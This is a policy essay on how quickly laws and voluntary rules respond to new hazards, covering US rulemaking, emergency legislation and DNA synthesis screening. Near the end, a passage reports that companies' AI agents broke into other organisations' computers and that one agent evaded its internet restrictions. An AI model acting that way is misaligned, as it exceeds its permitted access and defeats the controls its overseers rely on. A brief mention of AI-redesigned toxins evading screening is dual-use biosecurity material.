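An agency that hurries may lose the time it saved if a court overturns its rule. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) examined economically significant rules that US agencies proposed between 2007 and 2010, measuring the time from when an agency sent its proposal to the White House for review until it issued the final rule. Agencies finished sooner when they closely involved more types of staff, such as lawyers and economists as well as subject experts. Each additional type was associated with a time more than 30% shorter.

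But the faster rules appeared more likely to fail in court. When a rule took one standard deviation less time (a measure of how widely the rules' durations varied), the chance that a court would set aside at least part of it was more than seven percentage points higher. Haste may not have caused the defeats, because an administration may push hardest for the rules it cares about most, and those may also attract the most determined lawsuits.

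Even if haste was the cause, hurrying might still be worthwhile. Suppose a defeat adds three years to an agency's work. Raising the risk of defeat by seven percentage points then adds about two and a half months on average, so hurrying is worthwhile if it saves more time than that. But after the EPA lost the asbestos case in 1991, it took 33 years to produce another ban. If a defeat adds that much time, the same increase in risk adds about 28 months on average.

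### Loper Bright and major questions

Until 2024, US courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a principle called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This could matter a good deal for new hazards, because an agency often has to argue that general words in an old statute cover a substance that didn't exist when lawmakers wrote it.

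The early evidence comes largely from the Fifth Circuit. In the methylene chloride case, the judges relied on *Loper Bright* when they assessed for themselves how the EPA had measured risk. In a case about sulfur dioxide near a Texas power plant, a panel ruled for the EPA in 2024 and reversed itself in 2025. Its second opinion repeatedly cited *Loper Bright*, according to E&E News' *Texas court reverses itself in power plant case*.

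Lawyers disagree about how much *Loper Bright* mattered there. Business Law Today's *5th Circuit Establishes New Standard for EPA on Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* attributes the revised opinion to it. A commentator for the American College of Environmental Lawyers argues that the decision did not depend on it, and quotes the judges as saying that courts must still defer to agencies' findings of fact. *Loper Bright* might even save time in the long run, because once a court has settled what a statute means, the next administration can't reinterpret it.

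The *major questions doctrine* also limits agencies by requiring clear permission from Congress before they decide a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2022 to reject the approach behind the EPA's Clean Power Plan. The doctrine is unlikely to affect the listing of one more drug. But if a health agency used a general power over disease to require a license for every machine that makes DNA, manufacturers would probably argue that Congress had never clearly allowed it, even if the danger were real.

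### Who can overrule the agency?

Some people object to delegation even when it works. The DEA's unelected administrator brought thousands of substances under some of the country's heaviest criminal penalties without public comment or court review. Defenders can reply that elected lawmakers had granted this power, limited it to emergencies and could take it back. The strength of that reply depends on how easily lawmakers can revoke the power.

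In the EU, a law can let the European Commission adopt *delegated acts*, which change or add to the law's non-essential parts. The law must state the aims, scope and duration of this power. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, usually within two months, and either can revoke the power. Since 2017, the Commission has been able to use delegated acts to ban new recreational drugs across the EU after a scientific risk assessment. Member states then have up to six months to put the ban into national law. The EU process is slower than the DEA's temporary route, but its bans don't expire after two years.

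The US Congress can also cancel a recent regulation by a simple majority in each chamber. But the president must sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so this safeguard is useful mainly just after a change of president.

The advantage of court review and expiry dates (*sunset clauses*) is that a rule can take effect before anyone has finished checking it. Companies had to obey the asbestos ban throughout the lawsuit. The two-year limit on the fentanyl order forced Congress to revisit the subject, and the first extension required the GAO study of the order's effects. But Congress later put some extensions into large spending bills, which members could hardly reject over one drug provision.

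These safeguards did little for people who handle a substance that turns out to be harmless. In 2019, a group of federal agencies recommended a quicker way to remove such substances from Schedule I. Congress made research on Schedule I drugs easier in 2025 but left out the quicker removal process. The DEA added thousands of substances in three months, but it must complete the full procedure, including the eight-factor evaluation, to remove one.

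## What do emergency powers and crisis laws show?

The DEA could list thousands of fentanyl-related drugs in three months because Congress had given it a temporary power for emergencies. Governments and legislatures have other ways to act quickly in a crisis:

- A legislature can *fast-track* a statute by taking it through the usual stages with much shorter gaps between them.
- A government can declare an emergency, which gives it extra powers that a constitution or an earlier statute reserves for that situation.
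- An agency can issue a binding regulation without first publishing a proposal for comment.

The US response to COVID-19 used all of these. As GAO recounts, the health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, six weeks before the president declared a national emergency. In the CARES Act, Congress told the Small Business Administration to write the rules for a new loan programme without notice and comment. In April, the health department cited its own declaration when it changed Medicare and Medicaid rules without asking for comments first.

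### How quickly can a legislature pass a law?

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) lists more than 30 bills that UK governments had hurried through Parliament in about 20 years. A law professor estimated that these made up less than 5% of the total. The table shows some of them and two later acts, whose dates come from Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* (2025) and The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad*.

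| Act | What prompted it | Time in Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | The threatened closure of a steelworks | 1 day |
| European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 | The Brexit trade deal | 1 day |
| Criminal Justice (Terrorism and Conspiracy) Act 1998 | A bombing in Omagh, Northern Ireland | 2 days |
| Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 | The financial crisis | 3 days |
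| Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 | A court ruling | About a week |
| Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 | A court ruling | 17 days |
| Criminal Evidence (Witness Anonymity) Act 2008 | A court ruling | Under 3 weeks |
| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 | The attacks of 11 September | About a month |

A UK bill normally has one parliamentary session, about a year, in which to pass. Kenneth Baker, who introduced the Dangerous Dogs Act as home secretary in June 1991, told the committee that without fast-tracking he would have had to wait nearly a year for a law. The House of Commons agreed to a timetable that ended at four in the morning. The House of Lords then took its usual time over the bill, which casts some doubt on the need for an all-night sitting, although the hurry in the Commons also left the Lords enough time before the summer break.

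Other legislatures can move quickly too. In December 2007, Canada's Parliament took two days to pass a law that let a nuclear reactor restart, because the shutdown had reportedly left hospitals short of medical isotopes. The EU's process is more complicated, but the European Parliament used its urgent procedure for 35 proposals between July 2019 and December 2021, 24 of them on COVID-19 and 11 on Brexit. Laws that the EU settled at first reading in this period took 12 months on average, or 16 months if the urgent ones are excluded, which implies that the urgent laws took no more than a few months on average. The rules for a common COVID-19 certificate took three months, even though the institutions had to negotiate over the text.

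German governments were rarely able or willing to speed up lawmaking between autumn 1990 and autumn 2013, according to Riedl's *The Metronome of Legislation*, which recorded every procedural step behind the laws adopted in that period. Riedl uses the law that stabilised the financial markets in 2008 to show how much they could speed up the process.

A legislature can therefore complete the formal steps of passing a national statute in a day or two. But most laws couldn't pass that quickly, because governments tend to fast-track the bills they expect to win. One witness told the Lords committee that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years in which Parliament had refused a request to hurry. The European Parliament similarly says that its urgent laws were narrow and often temporary, and had support across the political spectrum.

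The time these laws spent in Parliament also doesn't include earlier preparation. The Home Office drew up plans for an anti-terrorism law in 1973, the year before bombings in Guildford and Birmingham led Parliament to pass one. Parts of the 1998 act had also been proposed long before the Omagh bombing.

Disagreement among lawmakers can slow even an emergency bill. In 2005, the UK government needed new anti-terrorism powers before its old ones expired, but the Commons and the Lords wanted different terms. The two chambers sat for 36 hours, and each considered the bill five times after the Lords had given it a third reading. They agreed partly because the deadline, like a crisis, made further delay risky.

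### Regulations first, comments later

A US agency may skip notice and comment if it finds *good cause*, meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO reported in August 2026 that agencies had issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025 (about 11%) without a prior proposal.

Of the 128 rules, 116 were *interim final rules*, which an agency issues first and may revise after reading comments. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of these and relied on other exceptions or specific statutes for most of the rest. The other 12 were *direct final rules*, which agencies use for uncontroversial changes and must withdraw if they receive adverse comments. Eleven of the 12 set energy or water standards.

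Agencies issued 45 of the 128 rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with ten at most in any year from 2013 to 2019. Fifty-five of the rules responded to COVID-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of those. Only 18 of the 55 COVID-19 rules (33%) included information on economic effects, compared with 93% of interim rules issued before the public health emergency and 93% of those issued after it.

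Much of this difference comes from the small business loan programme, which accounted for 30 rules that did not report economic effects. Of the other 25 COVID-19 rules, 18 (72%) did. So most agencies still published some analysis during the emergency, though less often than usual. GAO did not assess the quality of the analysis or whether agencies had been right to claim good cause.

These rules are only weak evidence about how fast an agency could restrict a new hazard. More than half of the COVID-19 rules were about lending money to businesses, and a company is less likely to fight a loan than a ban on its product. GAO counted the rules but did not measure how much time agencies had saved.

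After issuing the 116 interim rules, agencies invited comments on 115 and received some on 109. They later issued final versions of 52 and discussed the comments in 49 of those. The other 64 had no later final version, so an interim rule can remain in force for years without the agency formally answering its critics.

Agencies can use the same shortcut to remove protections. In April 2025, the president directed agencies in a memorandum to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment where they could show good cause. GAO says it is too early to know how this will affect longer-term trends.

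### Schedules that stayed fixed

Good cause also lets an agency waive the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect. But an emergency declaration doesn't cancel a waiting period unless the law lets someone waive it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the FDA still had to give 15 days' notice of its first COVID-19 vaccine meeting, more than ten months into the public health emergency.

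Some fast-track procedures for passing laws have a minimum wait. In 2009, the Northern Ireland Assembly's "accelerated passage" skipped the committee stage but still required at least ten days. The Assembly's officials recognised that it might need to act faster than that.

A crisis can also delay other laws. All negotiations between the EU's institutions stopped in mid-March 2020 and resumed slowly in mid-May, and the European Parliament limited its first plenary sessions of the pandemic to urgent business. Baker thought his hurried bills had probably slowed other legislation. If faster research produced several emergencies at once, a parliament would have to divide its time among them and could not clear its agenda for each one.

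### Did the hurried laws work?

Many people who gave evidence to the Lords committee thought fast laws were bad laws, but they had little proof. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called rushed laws "invariably bad", yet its representative couldn't name a fast-tracked law, apart from the Dangerous Dogs Act, that had proved redundant or unworkable. Critics of that act say poor drafting led to many court cases. Baker blamed the cases on later amendments, which in effect ended the automatic destruction of banned dogs and let their owners keep arguing in court about the breed.

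The 1998 anti-terrorism act is a clearer failure. Its main provision allowed courts to convict people of belonging to a banned organisation based on a senior police officer's opinion. About ten years later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales knew of no prosecution there that had used the act. In Northern Ireland, the police had never been willing to disclose the intelligence behind an officer's opinion. But ordinary laws also go unused, and nobody gave the committee a comparison of failure rates for emergency and ordinary laws. One professor said there was little academic work on emergency bills of any kind.

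A government may also use an urgent bill to pass measures that aren't urgent. John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, called the temptation to do this "nearly irresistible". For example, the government had long planned to make it a crime to conspire to commit offences abroad, and it added this to the 1998 act. The 2001 anti-terrorism act included a general power to freeze assets, which the government used in 2008 against Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank.

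Lawmakers have little chance to notice such additions when a bill passes in a day. The Lords committee received the 2020 Brexit bill less than 24 hours before the House did and could not carry out its normal assessment, according to UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU (Future Relationship) Bill*. A few weeks can make a difference. About six weeks passed between the 2008 court ruling on anonymous witnesses and the new act, and the government used some of that time to consult the Law Society, which believed it had influenced the law. Other groups still thought the debate was too short.

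### Temporary powers that lasted

The powers in the 1974 anti-terrorism act lapsed after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament kept renewing them in one form or another, and in 2000 it moved many of them into a permanent act. Baker thought the renewals were useful because they let Parliament debate the terrorist threat. Brice Dickson, a law professor in Belfast, replied that the debates were short and that members received little evidence of how the act was working.

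An expiry date is a stronger safeguard when renewal takes more effort. Under New Zealand's Biosecurity Act 1993, the government can make regulations during a biosecurity emergency, but they lapse unless Parliament passes an act to confirm them.

The UK's 2025 steel act gave ministers powers to direct steel companies, with no expiry date. Lord Hunt of Wirral proposed limiting the powers to one year, but the Lords passed the bill unamended the same day (Hansard's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate*, 2025). A longer bill on nationalising steel companies followed in 2026. It dealt with the repeal of the emergency act, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, and became law on 15 July, 15 months after the emergency act. The Lords amended this bill's expiry clause so that ministers could extend the new powers only in increments (Westminster Brief's *Steel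 Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*).

### Do broad emergency powers save lives?

At least 137 countries had a declared state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13%, as unconstitutional. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate their constitutions in this way. Violations were also more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because some governments skipped the vote.

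Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt also tested whether emergency powers help countries survive natural disasters. In *Emergencies* (2021), they scored constitutions by how much power they gave the government in an emergency, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They compared deaths from earthquakes, floods, epidemics and other disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After allowing for the number of people affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this link.

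Bjørnskov and Voigt think that some governments use a disaster to pursue other aims, such as silencing critics, instead of saving lives. They interpret their results as causal, partly because natural disasters strike regardless of a country's constitution. They also found no sign that countries with more disasters had written stronger emergency powers into their constitutions.

However, the randomness of disasters doesn't mean that countries' constitutions differ at random. Countries whose founders gave leaders sweeping powers may also have weaker hospitals or more corrupt officials. Bjørnskov and Voigt allowed for income, type of government, region and several other differences, but they could not measure everything. They also found much the same link whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using emergency powers caused the deaths, we would expect a stronger link where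 governments had declared one. That comparison was imprecise, though, so it doesn't rule out a causal effect.

The scores also leave out emergency powers that come from ordinary statutes, as *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* explains. Much of the US response to COVID-19 relied on such statutes. Overall, the research gives good reason to doubt that broader constitutional powers save lives, but only weak evidence that they increase deaths. It doesn't test narrow powers over a particular hazard, such as the power to ban a chemical for two years.

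### Acting on a warning

Most crisis laws come after an event that everyone can see. This may be soon enough for a toxic solvent. If it poisons ten workers, a ban a week later still protects everyone who hasn't yet used it. But if someone releases an engineered virus that spreads easily, a ban on making the virus will do little to stop people from infecting one another. Lawmakers could still fund vaccines or close borders, but they would have missed their chance to prevent the outbreak.

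Governments may also lack the legal power to act before an event. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy notes that few countries' emergency provisions mention natural disasters and even fewer mention health emergencies. Ireland's provisions cover only war or armed rebellion, so they would not apply to a credible warning about a new pathogen or to the outbreak itself.

Parliaments have occasionally passed emergency laws in response to a warning alone. On 15 November 2001, the UK's High Court ruled that the country's law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, then said he would use the UK as a base for human cloning (CORDIS's *UK government acts to close legal loophole on human cloning*). The government introduced a bill on 22 November (spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning*, 2001), and Parliament passed it a week later. It became law on 4 December,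 19 days after the ruling (Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 Explanatory Notes*, 2001). The act made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, which no one had yet done in the UK.

The steel act also came before the harm it was meant to prevent. PoliticsHome's *Bill To Save British Steel Passes In One Day* reports that ministers recalled Parliament when it became clear that Scunthorpe's blast furnaces could close. The European Parliament likewise hurried through three contingency laws before the UK's expected departure from the EU in March 2019.

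These warnings were unusually easy to act on. Antinori had announced his plan, the steelworks was in visible trouble, and Brexit had a date. The UK government had also said many times that it opposed reproductive cloning and intended to ban it, so ministers did not have to work out a policy in a fortnight. Warnings about engineered pathogens rarely come with a named culprit or a date, and experts disagree about how likely an attack is. These cases also cannot show how often a warning is enough to produce a law, because they leave out the warnings that lawmakers ignored.

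An emergency law passed on a false alarm can also do harm, and how much depends on what it bans. The Court of Appeal later overturned the cloning ruling and held that the older law had covered cloned embryos all along, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*. The emergency act was therefore less necessary than it had seemed, but it did little harm because it banned something hardly anyone wanted to do and did not ban cloning for medical research. A sudden ban on machines that make DNA would stop work in thousands of legitimate laboratories. Lawmakers would reasonably want stronger evidence before voting for it, and gathering it would take up some of the time that fast-tracking saves.

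## Can standards and voluntary rules fill the gap?

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company that makes the DNA molecule and ships it to them, a service called *DNA synthesis*. Some of these companies have *screened* their orders since the early 2000s, comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Companies can do this without a new law, whereas a sudden ban on machines that make DNA would require one.

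For most of that time, screening was a matter of soft law. Soft law takes several forms, and people have different reasons to obey each:

| Form | Example | What someone risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norm | Biologists' shared expectation that suppliers will screen | The disapproval of colleagues |
| Industry code | A screening protocol that suppliers write together | Expulsion from the industry group |
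| Technical standard | An international standard for making synthetic genes | The loss of customers who insist on the standard |
| Company commitment | A supplier's public promise to screen every order | Bad publicity, or a lawsuit if the promise misled customers |

Buyers, research funders and insurers can enforce any of these privately. A university can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't screen, a funder can withhold a grant, and an insurer can charge a careless company more. Courts can also give soft law some force, because they may consider what careful firms in the same industry do when deciding whether a company was negligent.

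Soft law can become binding when a contract or statute refers to it. A grant agreement, for example, can oblige a laboratory to follow an otherwise voluntary code. A statute can also refer to a code without requiring anyone to adopt it. In 2022, California told one of its state university systems to buy synthetic genes only from suppliers with safeguards, and to consider adopting an industry group's screening criteria.

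### From a synthetic poliovirus to an industry code

In 2002, scientists in New York State reported that they had made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. One of them said they meant it as a warning about terrorism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what companies and governments did next.

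Congress acted fairly quickly, making the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime in December 2004, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. But the statute covered any virus that shared at least 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless relative used as a smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that an ordinary order might involve them in a serious crime. Two years later, the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the provision.

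In June 2006, a reporter for the *Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA and have it sent to a house in London. The newspaper found that many suppliers screened orders only some of the time or not at all. That summer, seven companies formed a group to agree on common security practices and lobby for better-drafted laws. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

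A second group, founded by five German firms, began discussing a code of conduct in April 2008. Under this code, software would compare each order with a public database, and a human expert would examine the closest match. Experts were expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest suppliers, proposed a cheaper method in which software alone would check orders against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. Critics pointed out that this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies had withdrawn the idea by September.

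In November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other suppliers in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Much like the German-led code, its protocol required experts to review suspicious matches. Members also had to refuse some orders and keep screening records for eight years. Competition had nearly produced a weaker code, but criticism was enough to prevent it, perhaps because a disaster caused by one supplier would hurt them all.

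### Federal guidance, twice withdrawn or replaced

The US biosecurity advisers had recommended in December 2006 that the government make common screening standards mandatory and require federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that complied. A government working group preferred voluntary guidance, which would need no new regulator and would be easier to update than a law. The health department issued the guidance in October 2010 and did not publish a revised version until October 2023.

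DNA synthesis had changed a great deal in those 13 years. In 2018, Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many experts had thought too large to build from synthetic DNA. The first guidance covered only double-stranded DNA and recommended that suppliers detect dangerous stretches of 200 or more *nucleotides*, the chemical letters of a genetic sequence. The revision lowered the threshold to 50, added RNA and single-stranded DNA, and extended the advice to companies that make *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that produce DNA in a customer's laboratory.

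The Biden administration then tied federal research funding to screening. In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the final version, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared that they followed it. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within about three months. They missed the deadline by well over a year, and Epstein and colleagues report that some researchers no longer knew which rules applied to them.

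The replacement came on 5 November 2026. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that supports mandatory screening, explains how it differs from the earlier framework. Suppliers, who previously only had to vouch for themselves, must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will also test the suppliers. New benchtop synthesizers must normally refuse any job that verified software hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

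The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisers recommended tying research money to screening. It applies only to people who receive that money. Another administration could revise it, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

### Is soft law faster?

The history of DNA screening provides several measured times:

| Document | Work began | Published | Time |
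|---|---|---|---|
| German-led industry code | April 2008 | November 2009 | 19 months |
| First federal guidance | June 2007 | October 2010 | 40 months |
| Revised federal guidance | August 2020 | October 2023 | 38 months |
| First funding framework | October 2023 | April 2024 | 6 months |
| Replacement funding policy | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 months |

Both voluntary federal documents took more than three years. That is not much less than GAO's four-year average for binding US rules, and far more than the Cato Institute's median of 13 months, although the studies measure from different starting points. The revision took even longer if counted from 2018, when officials first held meetings about it and then let the work lapse. Public consultation accounted for little of the delay. Federal Register (2023) records a comment period of just over 120 days, about a tenth of the time from the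 first request for comments to the final text.

The quickest document in the table was written under a presidential order that set a deadline. This fits the earlier evidence that agencies write binding rules quickly when an administration makes them a priority. Voluntary rules also require agreement, and officials can neglect them as easily as binding ones.

International standards are no quicker. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations, says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. In 2024 it published ISO 20688-2, on the production and quality of synthetic genes. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, much of this standard concerns things like purity, but it also includes instructions for producers to screen sequences and customers. It covers only double-stranded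 DNA, and countries are not required to follow it.

The EU's AI Act shows how a slow standard can delay a binding law. If a company follows an official European standard, regulators will presume it meets the corresponding duty under the act. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. Their committees started work before the EU had settled the act's text, and their members, many of whom work for companies, had to reach broad agreement. They missed the deadline. Without the standards, companies could not be sure which technical measures would satisfy the law, which was one reason the EU postponed the act's high-risk duties in July 2026.

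### Redesigned toxins and a software patch

Soft law can be much faster than legislation when the people who find a problem can also fix it. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised the DNA that encodes them. The researchers came from Microsoft, two large DNA suppliers, several developers of screening software and other organisations, and they also helped to develop a patch. In a second round of tests, the software flagged all but 3% of the dangerous orders.

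The patch was ready by the time the study appeared. It reached suppliers as an update to their screening software, so nobody had to amend the federal guidance or wait for an agency's approval. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that major suppliers updated their methods. In later tests with shorter pieces of redesigned sequences, some tools still did much better than others.

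This speed depends on suppliers already having a screening system. A supplier with no screening software has nothing to update, and one with an old version may not install the patch. A law could require suppliers to keep their software up to date but leave the technical details to engineers, so that repairs could still be made quickly.

### How many suppliers screen, and how well?

The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found in 2015 that suppliers widely followed the first federal guidance voluntarily. But IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries had clear rules.

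The figure of 69 probably understates how much DNA suppliers screen. Some may screen without saying so, and the count treats a small workshop the same as a global company. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the international consortium, although China has no national screening policy.

Suppliers that screen orders may also fail to catch dangerous ones. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. Members of the consortium did about as badly as the rest, with 12 of its 13 members filling the order, compared with 24 of the other 25 suppliers.

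The consortium replied that the test was misleading. It argued that its members had followed the protocol correctly and knew that the orders came from people connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Even if the consortium is right, its defence shows that a supplier can comply fully with a code and still send out the pieces of a dangerous virus, a risk that studies measuring only compliance would miss.

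Another 2024 study, based on interviews with 18 suppliers, found that they were wary of every order but used quite different methods. The study attributed these differences to a lack of standard oversight. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

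### Who remains outside?

The new US policy leaves out laboratories, companies and individuals that don't use federal research money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, several American experts welcome the policy but see other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says it covers new benchtop synthesizers but not the many already in use, which makers don't have to take back. She adds that scientists can also alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

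Two bills in Congress would go further. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one in January 2026. It would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. By mid-November, NTI was urging lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

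The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen or face fines of up to 5% of its worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. New Zealand's government has proposed mandatory screening too, but its bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary guidance since 2024.

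A law in one large market could affect suppliers elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If the United States required screening of all synthetic DNA sold there, foreign suppliers would have to comply or give up those customers. They could still treat orders from other countries differently.

### Promises under competition

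A DNA supplier that screens orders bears costs its rivals can avoid. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. The problem is worse for AI developers that promise to stop work, because a pause can cost far more than a delayed order.

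Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its AI models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened the pledge, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company could change the pledge without anyone else's consent because it had written the pledge itself.

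Several companies nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent evaded its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

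These pauses came within weeks, much sooner than a new statute usually could. But the companies acted after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. It is also hard to tell how much their safety policies mattered, because fear of lawsuits, customers or regulators might have led them to pause anyway.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could make broken promises easier to notice, but the accord is voluntary and gives no court the power to punish them.

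### Who writes the rules?

Critics of soft law also worry about capture, since the companies that must follow a code often write it. The first DNA suppliers' group openly hoped to influence legislation. Large suppliers might favour rules that small competitors can't afford, a risk that Mehta and Hopkins see in mandatory screening. They suggest public NIST standards and a larger market for outside screening services, so that small suppliers needn't build their own systems. Two organisations already offer free screening software.

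Industry support for a law therefore doesn't prove that the law is good. In June 2026, the signatories of an open letter asked Congress to make screening mandatory. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, which helped to arrange the letter. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a single mandatory standard would protect against capture by putting every supplier under the same duty. Whether it would do so depends on how the standard treats small firms, but the manufacturers' stated reason for supporting a mandate is plausible: they already pay for screening and want their rivals to pay too.

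The public has less say in most codes and standards than in a statute. Few citizens know when an ISO committee is meeting, and the suppliers' groups answered mainly to their members. Governments can consult the public on voluntary guidance, as the US health department did before issuing each version of its guidance. For DNA screening, though, full openness would be dangerous. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to keep criminals from knowing which suppliers might let an order through, and some commenters on the federal guidance warned that a public list of dangerous sequences could be misused. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a supplier is careful.

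Defenders of soft law can reply that it prepares the way for binding law, and the evidence from DNA screening partly supports this. The consortium's 2009 protocol already combined sequence checks, customer checks and eight years of records, and all three reappear in the November 2026 policy. The 50-nucleotide threshold went from comments on the federal guidance into the revised version, then into the ISO standard and the new policy. Legislators who take up the two bills can study a screening system that companies have tried out for years instead of having to invent one.

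But voluntary screening may also have made a law seem less urgent. In 2007 the working group chose guidance partly to avoid building a regulatory system, and in 2010 Gronvall, who now worries about gaps in the new policy, argued against stricter oversight. Nobody can know how a mandatory rule would have worked in those years. One written in 2007 might have repeated the mistake of the smallpox statute. That risk is a reason to test technical rules before making them binding, but it hardly justifies two decades of testing.

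## Must the gap between hazards and law widen?

People who say the gap between hazards and law is growing may mean that each binding rule takes longer to arrive, that more hazards lack a rule at any one time, or that the hazards without rules do more harm. One of these can increase while another decreases. If lawmakers halved the time they take to ban a solvent, but chemists invented dangerous solvents five times as often, each ban would come sooner, but there would be more dangerous solvents not yet banned at any one time.

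### Arrivals and waiting times

A short formula gives the average number of hazards without a rule:

L = λW

*Little's law*, which John Little proved in 1961, is L = λW, where L is the number of hazards waiting for legislation, λ (lambda) is the number of new hazards each year, and W is the average wait in years. It holds regardless of how much individual waits vary or the order in which lawmakers address the hazards, as long as the queue doesn't grow without limit.

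| New hazards a year | Average lag | Hazards without a rule at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 4 |
| 5 | 4 years | 20 |
| 5 | 31 months | About 13 |
| 5 | Under 10 months | 4 |

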